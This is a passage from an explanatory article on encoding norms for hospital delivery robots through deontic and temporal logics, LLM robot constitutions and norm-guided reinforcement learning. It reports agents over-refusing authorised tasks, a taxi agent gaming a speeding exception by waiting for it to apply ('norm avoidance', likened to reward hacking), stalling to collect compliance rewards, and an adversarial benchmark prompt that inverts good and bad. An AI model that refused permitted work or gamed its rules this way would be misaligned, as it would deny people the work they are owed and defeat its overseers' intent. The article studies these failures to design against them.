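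The second line removes the obligation to give way but doesn't forbid it, so robot B can still pull over with urgent blood on board if it has time to spare. Hospital staff could read and correct these lines without training, but the lines contain no deadline and don't show how strongly people insist on the rule. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, add the community that holds the norm, a force from −1 (strictly forbidden) to +1 (strictly required), and the extent to which people comply. They also found that prohibitions are less tied to one setting than prescriptions. Of the 80 leading prohibitions, 37 came up in only one of eight scenes, compared with 70 of the 80 leading prescriptions.

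Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, adds rules of inference. In the standard version, OA means that A is true in every acceptable world, which is a possible situation where everyone meets all their obligations. PA means that not-A isn't obligatory. Two principles matter here:

- If "A implies B" is obligatory and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory.
- Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

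The corridor rule becomes (patient ∧ ¬urgent) → O(give way) and (patient ∧ urgent) → P(¬give way), where ∧ means "and". A program can then work out what follows from the hospital's rules and look for contradictions before any robot moves. The logic can also represent a violation, since "B ought to give way" and "B does not give way" can both be true, but it cannot express that one thing happens before another. This doesn't matter for "you should not murder", but *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that many real duties, such as submitting a paper, have deadlines.

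Linear temporal logic describes a single sequence of states. With G for "always" and F≤5 for "within five seconds", the rule is

G((patient ∧ ¬urgent) → F≤5 give way)

A program can test this formula against a robot's log. The formula includes the deadline but not the obligation. One late response at 8 a.m. makes it false for the whole day, however well the robot behaves afterwards. The formula also leaves out the permission to keep going with urgent blood.

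Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, uses a paradox about obligations and permissions to argue that temporal logic might not be suitable for real-life norms. Alechina and Dastani (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the trouble comes from translating "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". This is indeed a poor translation. It would mean that a robot with permission to pass a patient had to do so sooner or later. A better one borrows an idea that Alan Anderson published in the 1950s, which defines an obligation through what follows from failing to meet it:

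G((patient ∧ ¬urgent ∧ ¬F≤5 give way) → violation)

The "violation" marker can be true at 8 a.m. and false at 9 a.m., so a log can contain several violations, and other rules can refer to them.

### What the robot does and what results

"Give way" could require an action, such as pulling in to the wall, or a state, such as the patient having 1.5 metres of free width. Suppose B pulls in to the wall, but a linen trolley on the other side leaves the patient only 80 centimetres. B has complied with the action norm, but the state norm is unmet. If a nurse then moves the trolley, the state norm is met without B doing anything more.

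A state norm leaves the robot free to choose the means, and action norms restrict that choice. In one of Scheutz and Arnold's cases, a care home resident in severe pain asks a robot for a painkiller a few hours early. The robot may not dispense medicine without a physician's direct consent. The physician is away for two hours and has told the robot that an early dose would do no harm, but hasn't authorised one. Under a norm to keep the patient out of extreme distress, the robot can try other means, such as talking to the patient. If those fail, the two norms conflict, and no notation is enough by itself to determine which takes priority.

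Some logicians combine the two forms in an operator that means "the agent ought to see to it that" a state holds. B did not see to it that the patient had room to pass, because that depended on the nurse. This version suits a hospital that wants results and wants to know which robot failed to deliver them.

### Rules that need a history

Suppose B must pull in to the wall within five seconds of a patient appearing, but takes eight. A snapshot at second 8 would show B by the wall and the patient walking past, so a checker needs the log to detect that B was three seconds late. It also needs a timer and a third verdict, "not yet settled", because at second 3 B has neither kept the rule nor broken it.

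The hospital also has to decide what happens to the duty after second 5. *Governing Governance* describes a notation, O(α < ρ < δ), for a duty to perform action ρ before δ, which arises under condition α. In such logics a duty carries over from one state to the next until the agent fulfils it. That seems right for the corridor, where a late robot should still get out of the way.

Separation of duties is another norm that depends on history. Staff in a hurry may be tempted to mark every sample as urgent, so the hospital could require a different person to confirm the marking. The finished record reads "urgent, confirmed" whether one nurse did both or two people did one each. The checker therefore has to store who marked each sample and apply this formula to every member of staff x:

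G(x marks the sample → G ¬(x confirms it))

### Exceptions to exceptions

The exemption for urgent blood may itself need an exception, for a patient on the way to emergency surgery. One way to write this is as three rules, each of which overrides the one above it:

1. Patient approaching: give way.
2. Patient approaching and urgent blood on board: no need to give way.
3. Patient approaching, urgent blood on board, and the patient is going to emergency surgery: give way.

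B sees a bed coming and concludes that it must give way. It checks its load, finds urgent blood and drops that conclusion. Then a porter calls out that the patient is going to surgery, and B again concludes that it must give way. Logicians call the rules behind this reasoning defeasible, because new information can defeat a conclusion without showing that any rule was false. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added.

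A designer can stay within classical logic by writing all the exceptions into the condition: patient ∧ (¬urgent ∨ surgery) → O(give way), where ∨ means "or". This gives the same verdicts. But B then has to prove that it is carrying no urgent blood before it can conclude that it must give way to an ordinary patient, and every further exception adds something else to rule out. With defeasible rules, B can act on rule 1 until it finds evidence for rule 2. The drawback is that its behaviour depends on what it hasn't noticed yet, and on the order of priority, which someone has to justify when norms conflict.

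### After the robot has broken the rule

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a norm that says what to do once another norm has been broken. Hospitals need many of these, since robots will sometimes fail, but standard deontic logic handles them badly. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a puzzle about a man who ought to help his neighbours and tell them he is coming. In a corridor version, each robot has a green light that invites people to pass:

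1. B ought to give way: O(give way).
2. It ought to be that if B gives way, it shows the green light: O(give way → light).
3. If B doesn't give way, it ought not to show the green light: ¬give way → O(¬light).
4. B doesn't give way: ¬give way.

These four statements are consistent in English, and a hospital might well want the first three as rules. In standard deontic logic, statements 1 and 2 imply O(light), by the first of the two principles above. Statements 3 and 4 imply O(¬light). The green light is therefore both obligatory and forbidden, which the second principle rules out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same contradiction from an example about apologising.

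Rewriting statement 2 or 3 doesn't help, because either change makes one of the hospital's rules redundant. If statement 2 becomes "give way → O(light)", it follows from statement 4, because in this logic a conditional with a false first part is always true. It would be just as true with "O(sound the horn)" at the end. If statement 3 becomes "O(¬give way → ¬light)", it follows from statement 1, and so does "O(¬give way → light)". The problem arises because obligations in this logic depend only on worlds in which every robot gives way, and these contain no information about what a robot should do after failing to.

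The usual remedy is to make obligations conditional. O(B | A) means that B holds in the best of the worlds where A holds, which requires a ranking of worlds. Here the ranking could be:

| Rank | Gives way | Green light |
|---|---|---|
| Best | yes | on |
| Second | yes | off |
| Third | no | off |
| Worst | no | on |

In the best world overall, B gives way. Among the worlds where B gives way, the best has the light on, and among those where it doesn't, the best has the light off. All three rules are true without contradiction. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses a small language consisting only of such conditional obligations and permissions. Each condition must be a single fact or its negation, so "patient approaching and no urgent blood" would first have to be named as a single fact.

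The robot still has to work out which of its conditional duties applies now, and a deadline can help. Until second 5, B can still give way and should plan to show the light. If B hasn't given way by then, it should keep the light off. Time doesn't help with a rule such as "stay out of the corridor during visiting hours, but if you are there, keep left", because a robot in the corridor during visiting hours is subject to both parts at once.

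### When giving way might not work

A robot can't guarantee that it will be out of the way in five seconds, because its wheels may slip or someone may step into the bay it was heading for. Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a branching-time logic: it considers all the ways the future could go from a given state, with their probabilities. A PCTL version of the rule could be

(patient ∧ ¬urgent) → P≥0.99(F≤5 give way)

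Here P stands for probability, not permission. The formula requires at least a 99 percent chance that the robot will have given way within five seconds. Suppose B has a 60 percent chance of getting clear in each second that it is still in the way. The chance that it is still there after five seconds is 0.4⁵, or about 1.02 percent, which is just over the 1 percent the formula allows. If the limit were six seconds, B would pass, with a 99.6 percent chance of having given way.

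Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, acknowledge that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but answer that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a broader argument for what is acceptable. It also matters where a checker applies the threshold. If one patient in 200 uses a walking frame, a robot could fail to give way to all of these patients and still give way in 99.5 percent of encounters. The checker will catch this if it tests the formula above in every state the robot can reach, because the chance of giving way to a patient with a frame would be zero.

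Makarova and Abbas put PCTL formulas inside the "ought to see to it that" operator. In their logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever is true when it maximises expected value. Duties are therefore compatible with expected utility on this account, but the value behind the duties is separate from the reward for the robot's job. Their example is a home-care robot that earns more reward for finishing sooner. Its client expects breakfast after the shower on most days and medication after breakfast except on fasting days, and may linger over coffee. They think that a designer who tried to balance speed against the client's expectations and habits through a reward alone would face many pitfalls, and that the balance is better written as a formula.

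### What counts as a patient, or as urgent

Every formula so far starts from facts such as "patient approaching", which a robot has to get from cameras, labels and databases. Connecting the words in a rule to sensor data is called the grounding problem. If the facts are wrong, even a correct formula gives wrong answers.

Missing information can be as harmful as false information. *Handling robot sociality* (Ribino, Lodato and Infantino) describes a system for Nao, a small humanoid robot, that keeps a list of the facts true at each moment and treats everything else as false. If B worked this way and its camera missed a patient behind a trolley, B would treat "patient approaching" as false and have no duty to give way, so it could injure the patient. If a nurse forgot to fill in the urgency field, B would treat "urgent" as false and stop for everyone, delaying a sample. The hospital could make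 such an injury less likely by rewriting the rule so that B may proceed only when "corridor clear of patients" is on the list.

When the robot has only a probability that a fact is true, it can use expected utility to decide what to do, as with the nurse's two parcels. Suppose failing to give way to a patient loses 20 units of utility and stopping needlessly for a visitor loses 1. If q is the probability that the person ahead is a patient, B should give way when 20q is greater than 1 − q, that is, when q is above about 5 percent.

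The choice of word can change the verdict even when the facts are clear. Scheutz and Arnold warn that a designer could describe the same movement as "contacting with force", "hitting" or "assaulting", and that the choice might affect the moral evaluation. A robot that stands in the corridor for nine seconds with 1.4 metres of free width is not "blocking" it under the ten-second definition used earlier, though a nurse with a trolley might disagree. If the rule prohibited "obstructing" and had no time limit, the same nine seconds could break it.

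Large models that interpret images can apply many such words without a definition, but they make mistakes. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which models were given written limits on what a robot could handle, such as a maximum weight, and asked to point to suitable objects in 164 images. The models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. The leading models identified the most likely injury in a written scenario about 92 percent of the time, but on videos GPT-5's accuracy was 40 points lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Smaller models, which are the most likely to fit on a robot, generally did worse. More reasoning before answering helped, and so did extra training on only 200 examples. These models date from 2025, so the exact figures are out of date.

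### Rules in plain language

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English, and asked "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall this remark and point out that language models have changed this. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of a model's prompt. The model then receives an image, a description of the situation and an instruction, and judges whether the instruction violates the constitution. The hospital could include its corridor rule in the constitution word for word.

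Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also built the ASIMOV benchmark to test such judgements. Some of its questions come from photographs of homes and offices to which an image generator added hazards, and others from hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The score is the proportion of answers that match people's own judgements. In an adversarial version, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to follow its constitution strictly. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024:

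| Constitution | Characters | Normal score | Adversarial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| What a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules based on images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal use, the rules improved the score by about five points at most. They made much more difference when the model's own moral judgement was unreliable, although the comparison slightly overstates their benefit, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable. Long, specific constitutions did best in the adversarial test. A model can apply a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" without having to judge what is good. But nobody is likely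 to review 300,000 characters of rules properly, and that many rules also slow the robot down.

The amendments are a plain-language version of exceptions to exceptions. A language model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong answer, adds a clause to cover it, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. Five rounds of amendments raised one constitution's average score over the two tests from 68.7 to 80.6 percent, but ten rounds lowered that of Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 percent. The amended rules also tended to become wordy and similar to one another. Unlike the three numbered rules for urgent blood, they have no fixed order of priority, so a program can't prove in advance which clause will take precedence.

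Writing norms in plain language doesn't remove the grounding problem either. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as unacceptable because it classified the banana as fragile. It also flagged cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues call the banana result a failure of common sense, but regard whether to cut the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

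Models may also fail to use permissions. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), which tests software agents rather than robots, GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5 percent of unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7 percent of authorised tasks that looked risky. A robot with the same tendency might stop for every patient while carrying urgent blood, even though the hospital wrote the exemption to prevent that.

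### Norms that nobody states

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice norms that their instructions leave out. In each of 550 simulated scenes, a model saw a first-person view and received an everyday goal that it could reach with or without breaking a norm, such as giving way or staying out of a private room. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the plans reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but complied with the norm in only 24.7 percent. Compliance rose to 43.9 percent when the prompt mentioned the general kind of norm, and to 63.8 percent when it stated the rule.

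A further test with Gemini 3 Pro suggests that the main difficulty is grounding (identifying from the picture that a norm applies) rather than missing knowledge of the norms. The model complied in 21.6 percent of scenes without help, and in only 24.5 percent when given five general norms retrieved from a large database. A written description of the relevant objects and people that mentioned no norms raised compliance to 67.1 percent, close to the 70.4 percent it reached with the exact rule.

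When the rule was stated, however, failures in which a model sacrificed the goal to the norm, or the norm to the goal, rose from 6.8 to 21.9 percent of trials. Some of the unprompted failures may be less serious than they look. For example, no plan included washing used dishes unless a prompt hinted at it, but a model that takes its instructions literally might reasonably leave them alone. The scenes are synthetic and the plans short, and Zhao and colleagues don't present their norms as universal.

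Google DeepMind's newest robot models deal with some of these weaknesses. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure. Asking would help a robot that can't tell whether its blood sample is urgent. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's new reasoning model follows physical safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. The model also stops a humanoid robot when someone comes near and lets it resume work only once the area is clear.

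However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The conditions of use in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) rule out safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on this model to decide when its robots must stop for a patient.

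## Building norms into the decision loop

Once a norm is in a form that a program can check, engineers have to decide where in the robot's software to put it. Suppose robot A is carrying medicines to ward 5 and a bed is coming towards it along the corridor. Within about a second, A's software turns camera images into labels such as "patient approaching" and "bay free on the left", settles what A is trying to achieve, lists the possible moves (drive on, pull into the bay, stop, reverse), picks one and sends it to the motors. A norm can enter at four points:

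| Point of entry | What goes in | What comes out | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of goal | Requests and current obligations | The goal to pursue | The goal is acceptable but the means are not |
| Set of allowed actions | Labels and possible moves | The moves that break no norm | No move is left, or an allowed move leads to trouble later |
| Learning objective | The results of each move during training | Estimates of future reward and future violations | The labels are wrong, or training left out the situation |
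| Check before execution | The chosen move and the latest sensor data | The same move or a replacement | The replacement breaks another norm, such as stopping in the corridor |

Programs that handle norms at the first point usually work from a library of plans that someone has written in advance. Benoît Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, reviews several. In a design by Meneguzzi and Luck, the program deletes plans that would break a new prohibition and adds plans that fulfil a new obligation. Kollingbaum and Norman's program marks plans as forbidden but keeps them, so the agent can still act when every plan breaks a norm.

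A normative supervisor is a component that checks candidate actions against explicit norms and filters or re-ranks them. It can work at the second or fourth point.

### Jiminy: arguing before the robot moves

Jiminy is a normative supervisor by Liao and colleagues, named after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. It is designed for machines whose behaviour several parties have a say in. In one example, a smart home answers to a family, a manufacturer and the legal system. There is no time to consult these stakeholders just before a robot moves, so each has an "avatar", a set of rules that produces the arguments the stakeholder would make.

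Suppose A wants to stop in the corridor. The pharmacy's avatar argues that A may stop because it is handing medicines to a nurse. The fire officer's avatar attacks this argument because there is a free bay five metres away. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats the process with what is left. Here it accepts the fire officer's argument and rejects the pharmacy's, so A may not stop. If the ward's avatar adds that the bay is full of linen, the program rejects the fire officer's argument and accepts the pharmacy's, so A may stop.

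If this doesn't settle the matter, Jiminy pools the stakeholders' norms and knowledge and tries again. If that fails too, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the current context.

People can inspect the arguments afterwards, which makes the decision easy to explain. But Alcaraz points out that the reasoning uses computing power on a moving robot, and that anyone with access to the robot could read the avatars. A manufacturer might therefore leave out arguments that reveal how its product works.

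Jiminy also approves actions before their consequences are known. It might let A enter an empty lift, since no norm forbids that. If the doors then open in front of a resuscitation team, A can't leave without getting in the team's way.

### Filtering by the chance of success

The "ought to see to it that" logic of Makarova and Abbas, with its formulas about probabilities, comes with an algorithm that looks further ahead. It needs to know the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Given a formula and a minimum probability, it works as follows:

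1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula with at least the required probability.
2. For each state, compute the probability of satisfying the formula under the current policy.
3. For each available action, compute that probability if the robot takes this action once and then returns to the policy.
4. Discard the actions that fall below the minimum.
5. Among the rest, find the action with the highest expected reward, and switch to it if this improves the policy.
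6. Repeat until no state's action changes.

Suppose A must have at least a 90 percent chance of reaching ward 5 without blocking anyone. At a junction, the back corridor offers a 97 percent chance and a reward of 6, the main corridor 93 percent and 8, and a short cut 70 percent and 12. The algorithm discards the short cut and picks the main corridor.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm stops after finitely many steps, that its final policy satisfies the formula, and that no single permitted change of action would improve that policy. A better policy may still exist if reaching it takes two changes at once. For example, taking the lift might save A time only if A also changes its route on the next floor, and either change alone could slow it down.

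In the tests, the algorithm found the best policy, worth 71.05, in an environment with four states. In a grid with six states, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best one that satisfied the formula was worth 78.71. Making some random changes helped the algorithm escape such dead ends. On a harder formula, which required the robot to avoid a hazard, the most successful setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

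### Learning to expect violations

When nobody knows the probabilities, the robot can learn from experience which actions lead to violations. Emery Neufeld, a computer scientist at TU Wien, developed this approach as norm-guided reinforcement learning, beginning with *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022). After each move in training, a logic-based checker applies constitutive norms, which define such things as what counts as blocking, to the labels of the new state. It then works out which obligations and prohibitions are in force and counts how many the robot has broken.

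For every action in every state, the robot keeps one estimate of the total reward it can expect, as in ordinary Q-learning, and another of the number of norm violations. Once trained, it considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Avoiding violations has lexicographic priority over reward, so no delivery is valuable enough to outweigh a violation. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a family of learning algorithms converges to policies that are best in this sense.

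The lift is less of a problem for such a robot. If entering it in training often led to violations on the next floor, the robot's estimate of the violations that will follow from entering goes up, even though entering is permitted. The robot can also accept a small violation now to avoid several later.

In a variant, the designers set a limit on expected violations and the robot considers every action within it. If no action is within the limit, the robot takes the one with the fewest expected violations. Alcaraz objects that the limit is somewhat arbitrary.

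### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a "restraining bolt", an add-on that an outside authority can attach to a learning agent. The name comes from the *Star Wars* device that makes droids obey. The authority writes its requirements in temporal logic, using its own description of the world, which may differ from the agent's. Each formula becomes an automaton that tracks what has happened so far, much like a reward machine, and the agent earns extra reward when it satisfies the formula.

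Rewarding compliance with conditional norms can encourage a robot to stall. A robot complies with "give way if a patient approaches" for as long as the corridor is empty, so it could collect rewards by never finishing its round. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore penalise violations instead, using formulas that describe them. After each violation, the automaton resets so that it can detect the next one. The formulas can refer to earlier violations, so the method also handles contrary-to-duty obligations.

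The designers still had to find the penalties by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced this with a calculation. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives each objective its own reward.) The designers rank the norms, and an algorithm finds the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. Suppose the corridor norm comes first, the shared plan second and deliveries last, and robot B has three possible policies:

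| Policy | Corridor violations | Plan violations | Delivery reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Policy 1 should win, because it ties with policy 2 on the corridor and beats it on the plan. Let c be the penalty for a corridor violation and p the penalty for a plan violation.

- Policy 1 beats policy 2 if 10 − p > 16 − 2p, so p must be above 6.
- Policy 1 beats policy 3 if 10 − p > 30 − c, so c must be above 20 + p, which is at least 26.

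The smallest penalties are therefore just above 6 and 26. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a robot follows the ranking if it maximises its reward minus penalties calculated this way. As with any fixed penalty, the guarantee holds only in the environment for which the designers calculated the penalties. The robot still maximises expected utility, but the designers derived its utilities from the ranking.

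The guarantee also applies to discounted violations. At a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps away counts only 37% as much as an immediate one, so a robot can improve its score by delaying a violation. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations in tasks of limited length.

The 2025 paper tests the method on a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant has two norms, to reach the market before sunset and to avoid areas with bandits, but every route to the market passes through a bandit area. With only the norm against entering bandit areas, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first bandit area and avoided another that would have given it more to sell. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a bandit area. Reaching the market was the more important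 norm but had the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant already had a reason to go there.

In another test, the merchant was not allowed to cut wood for the first 15 steps, after which it could do so only if it was carrying none. It passed the first tree, cut wood at the second once the permission applied, and left the other trees alone. Each norm has its own estimate of expected violations, so the designers can suspend a norm without retraining the agent.

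### Priorities that give way a little

Strict priority among norms can stop a robot from acting at all, as it did with the hospital robots that never left their docks. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) therefore score policies in a way that favours higher-ranked norms without giving them strict priority. They multiply each norm's compliance, from 0 to 1, by a weight that grows by a factor b with each step up in rank.

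With b = 10, compliance with the top norm might have a weight of 100 and compliance with the second a weight of 10. A policy that lowers compliance with the top norm from 1 to 0.99 loses 1 point. If this raises compliance with the second norm from 0.4 to 0.9, the policy gains 5 points and is better overall. With b = 100, the weights are 10,000 and 100, so the policy loses 100 points and gains only 50, and the designers would reject the policy.

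The 2026 paper combines restraining bolts with neural networks, which can handle far more states than a table of estimates. Its test is a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts for extra points. One norm forbids eating ghosts. Another, which takes priority, requires the player to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. These are averages for PPO, one of the two learning methods tested:

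| Norms | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that missed the ghost deadline | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | not applicable | 89% | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts, but one before the deadline | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |

In the last row, the player ate about one ghost per game, which is what the two norms together require. The other learning method, DQN, did much worse on this conflict, missing the deadline in 41 percent of games and winning only 18 percent. When the agents learned from images of the game, they could follow some norms separately, but training failed when the norms conflicted. The penalty for missing the deadline came so long after the moves that caused it that the agents could not connect the two.

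Restraining bolts led to fewer violations of the norm against eating ghosts than two rival methods, which averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game. An earlier normative supervisor that corrected the player's moves during the game averaged 0.02, but it was tested in a larger maze where ghosts were easier to avoid.

### π-NoCCHIO: stakeholders as judges

The main design in Alcaraz's thesis, π-NoCCHIO, combines Jiminy's arguments with Neufeld's two estimates. (π is the usual symbol for a policy.) The avatars judge the robot's moves after it has made them, and only during training:

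1. Software turns the state that the robot has reached into facts, such as "stopped" and "in the corridor".
2. Each avatar uses its constitutive norms to turn the facts into arguments.
3. For each norm, the judge puts all the avatars' arguments together and works out whether the norm survives them. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them.
4. If the norm survives and the robot hasn't complied with it, the judge reports a violation.
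5. The robot updates its estimates of future reward and future violations.

After training, the hospital can remove the avatars to keep their contents private, and reconnect them to investigate an accident. Staff can also switch selected norms on or off while the robot is working. Alcaraz warns that an intruder could do the same, and suggests making the most sensitive norms impossible to override. If the arguments leave a norm undecided even after the ranking, the judge treats it as not in force, so the robot does not have to follow it.

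π-NoCCHIO can pick actions by strict priority or by a relaxed version called δ-lexicographic selection. In the relaxed version, the robot keeps every action whose expected violations are within a margin δ of the lowest, and then picks the one with the highest expected reward. With the numbers from an example in the thesis, A's choice of route might look like this:

| Route | Expected violations | Expected reward |
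|---|---|---|
| Back corridor | 0 | 10 |
| Main corridor | 0.2 | 15 |
| Through the isolation ward | 1 | 20 |

Under strict priority, A takes the back corridor. With δ = 0.3, it also considers the main corridor, since 0.2 is less than 0.3, and takes it because 15 is more than 10. With δ = 1, all three routes qualify and A goes through the isolation ward, although it expects to break a norm.

A small margin stops the robot from rejecting a good action because of a tiny error in its estimates. But the margin applies separately to each decision, so the violations it allows can add up. Twenty decisions that each add 0.2 expected violations add four in total.

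Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. At 10 percent, the margin here is 0.1 and A takes the back corridor. If someone opens a fourth route with five expected violations, the margin becomes 0.5 and A switches to the main corridor. The new route changes A's choice between two others, even though A would never take it. This is menu dependence, but no norm justifies it here, unlike in the case of the last dock.

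Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger on a ten-by-ten grid. A taxi company and the police are the stakeholders. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, and the last two have exceptions. In each version of the test, the taxi learned under both selection rules:

| Version | What is different | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
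| A | Every step costs reward | Reward of 77 out of a possible 79, no violations |
| B | Time costs nothing until the pickup | Best possible reward, 140.5, no violations |
| C | An operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | The taxi adapts and complies |
| D | A short cut crosses the pavement | Strict rule: avoids the short cut. Relaxed rule with δ = 1: takes it, with one violation and more reward |

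The experiments show that the taxi can learn norms with exceptions in a small world. They compare only the two selection rules, so they can't show whether the arguments work better than a simpler judge would.

### Waiting for the exception

The perfect score in version B is misleading. The taxi was allowed to speed if it was carrying a passenger in the evening, because it then counted as late. It learned to wait until evening to pick up the passenger so that it could speed under this exception.

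Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent creates conditions in which a norm no longer applies, and so defeats the norm's purpose without violating it. People do it too. Dog adoptions rose during the Covid-19 lockdowns, partly because owners could go out to walk their dogs. In the hospital, robot B doesn't have to give way to patients when it is carrying urgent blood. If samples become urgent after an hour, B might wait beside the laboratory until its sample is urgent.

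Not every use of an exception is avoidance. On Alcaraz's account, an agent has an excuse if something outside its control triggered the exception and it had no compliant way to reach its goal. It also has an excuse if it triggered the exception itself while pursuing another legitimate goal that it couldn't have reached otherwise.

Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed measure of what its designers want but does the task badly. In norm avoidance, the flawed measure is the number of norm violations. The two problems can occur separately, since a robot with a perfectly designed delivery reward could still exploit a badly worded exception to a norm. More careful wording would help, but Alcaraz doubts that designers can find every loophole in advance.

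The thesis proposes three remedies. Each gives the robot further estimates, including how likely each action is to trigger an exception. The robot counts as responsible for an exception if a different action would have made the exception less likely.

- Lex puts avoiding violations first, then avoiding behaviour that is permitted only because of an exception the robot is responsible for, and then reward. B no longer waits for its sample to become urgent. But if a nurse marks the sample as urgent, B may push past patients even when an empty back corridor leads to the same place.
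- Lex-C adds two concerns before reward: reaching the robot's goals, and complying with norms even when an exception applies. B now takes the back corridor. However, designers have to tell the robot which states count as goals.
- Lex-O also excuses a robot that triggered an exception on a compliant route to another goal. If collecting urgent blood is one of B's jobs, B can use the exemption that comes with it. This leaves a loophole, because B could collect the blood first in order to speed up its other deliveries.

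The test of responsibility is also crude. If B stops to let a bed pass, the delay makes its sample more likely to become urgent. Under the test, B would then be responsible for the exception merely because it gave way. Alcaraz's test environments don't include chance events of this kind, since every action in them has only one possible result. They cover six combinations of who triggered the exception, whether a compliant route exists and whether a second goal requires triggering it.

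### Computing time, hand-written rules and single learners

Checking arguments takes little computing time. On a laptop, Alcaraz's program took an average of 6 milliseconds to evaluate 2,000 arguments with 13,000 attacks between them, and the taxi learned its task in about ten minutes. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm took less than a fifth of a second, but the environments had no more than six states.

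Calculating penalties from a ranking of norms takes much more computation. For the merchant's two conflicting norms, it took about two and a half hours on a server and, Neufeld and colleagues report, up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The calculation may have to consider every policy that is best under some set of penalties. With 20 states and four actions, there could be as many as 4²⁰ such policies, or about a trillion, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states.

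For Pac-Man, they instead searched for good penalties by trying 100 sets for each combination of norms and training five policies with each set. The longest training runs took about five hours per policy on one processor core, or about 2,500 core-hours for one combination.

People also have to write the norms. The taxi needed ten constitutive rules and a set of attacks between arguments for only three norms. Alcaraz's ARIA algorithm extracts exceptions from records of past behaviour, but someone must supply the norm itself. The restraining bolts rely on correct labels. If a camera system mislabels a visitor as a patient during training, the robot gets an incorrect penalty and may learn the wrong behaviour.

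The agents in the taxi, merchant, Pac-Man and grid experiments learned partly by breaking norms, which harmed nobody because the experiments were simulated. The taxi chose at least 10 percent of its moves at random throughout training, and no hospital would allow a robot to do that among patients. A delivery robot would have to learn in a simulation first, and its estimates would be only as accurate as the simulated corridor, lift and people.

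Each experiment also had only one learning agent, and Makarova and Abbas treat any other agents as part of the environment's randomness. Suppose A learns that heading for the near dock leads to no violations, because B always charges at the far one. If B then learns to prefer the near dock, A's estimate will be wrong, and A may block the corridor while it waits for B to leave.

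## When norms conflict or cannot all be kept

In *Feats without Heroes*, a care home resident is in severe pain. The physician is away for two hours and hasn't authorised the home's robot or the nurse on duty to give an early dose. If talking to the resident doesn't help, the robot must break either the rule on consent or the norm to keep residents out of extreme distress.

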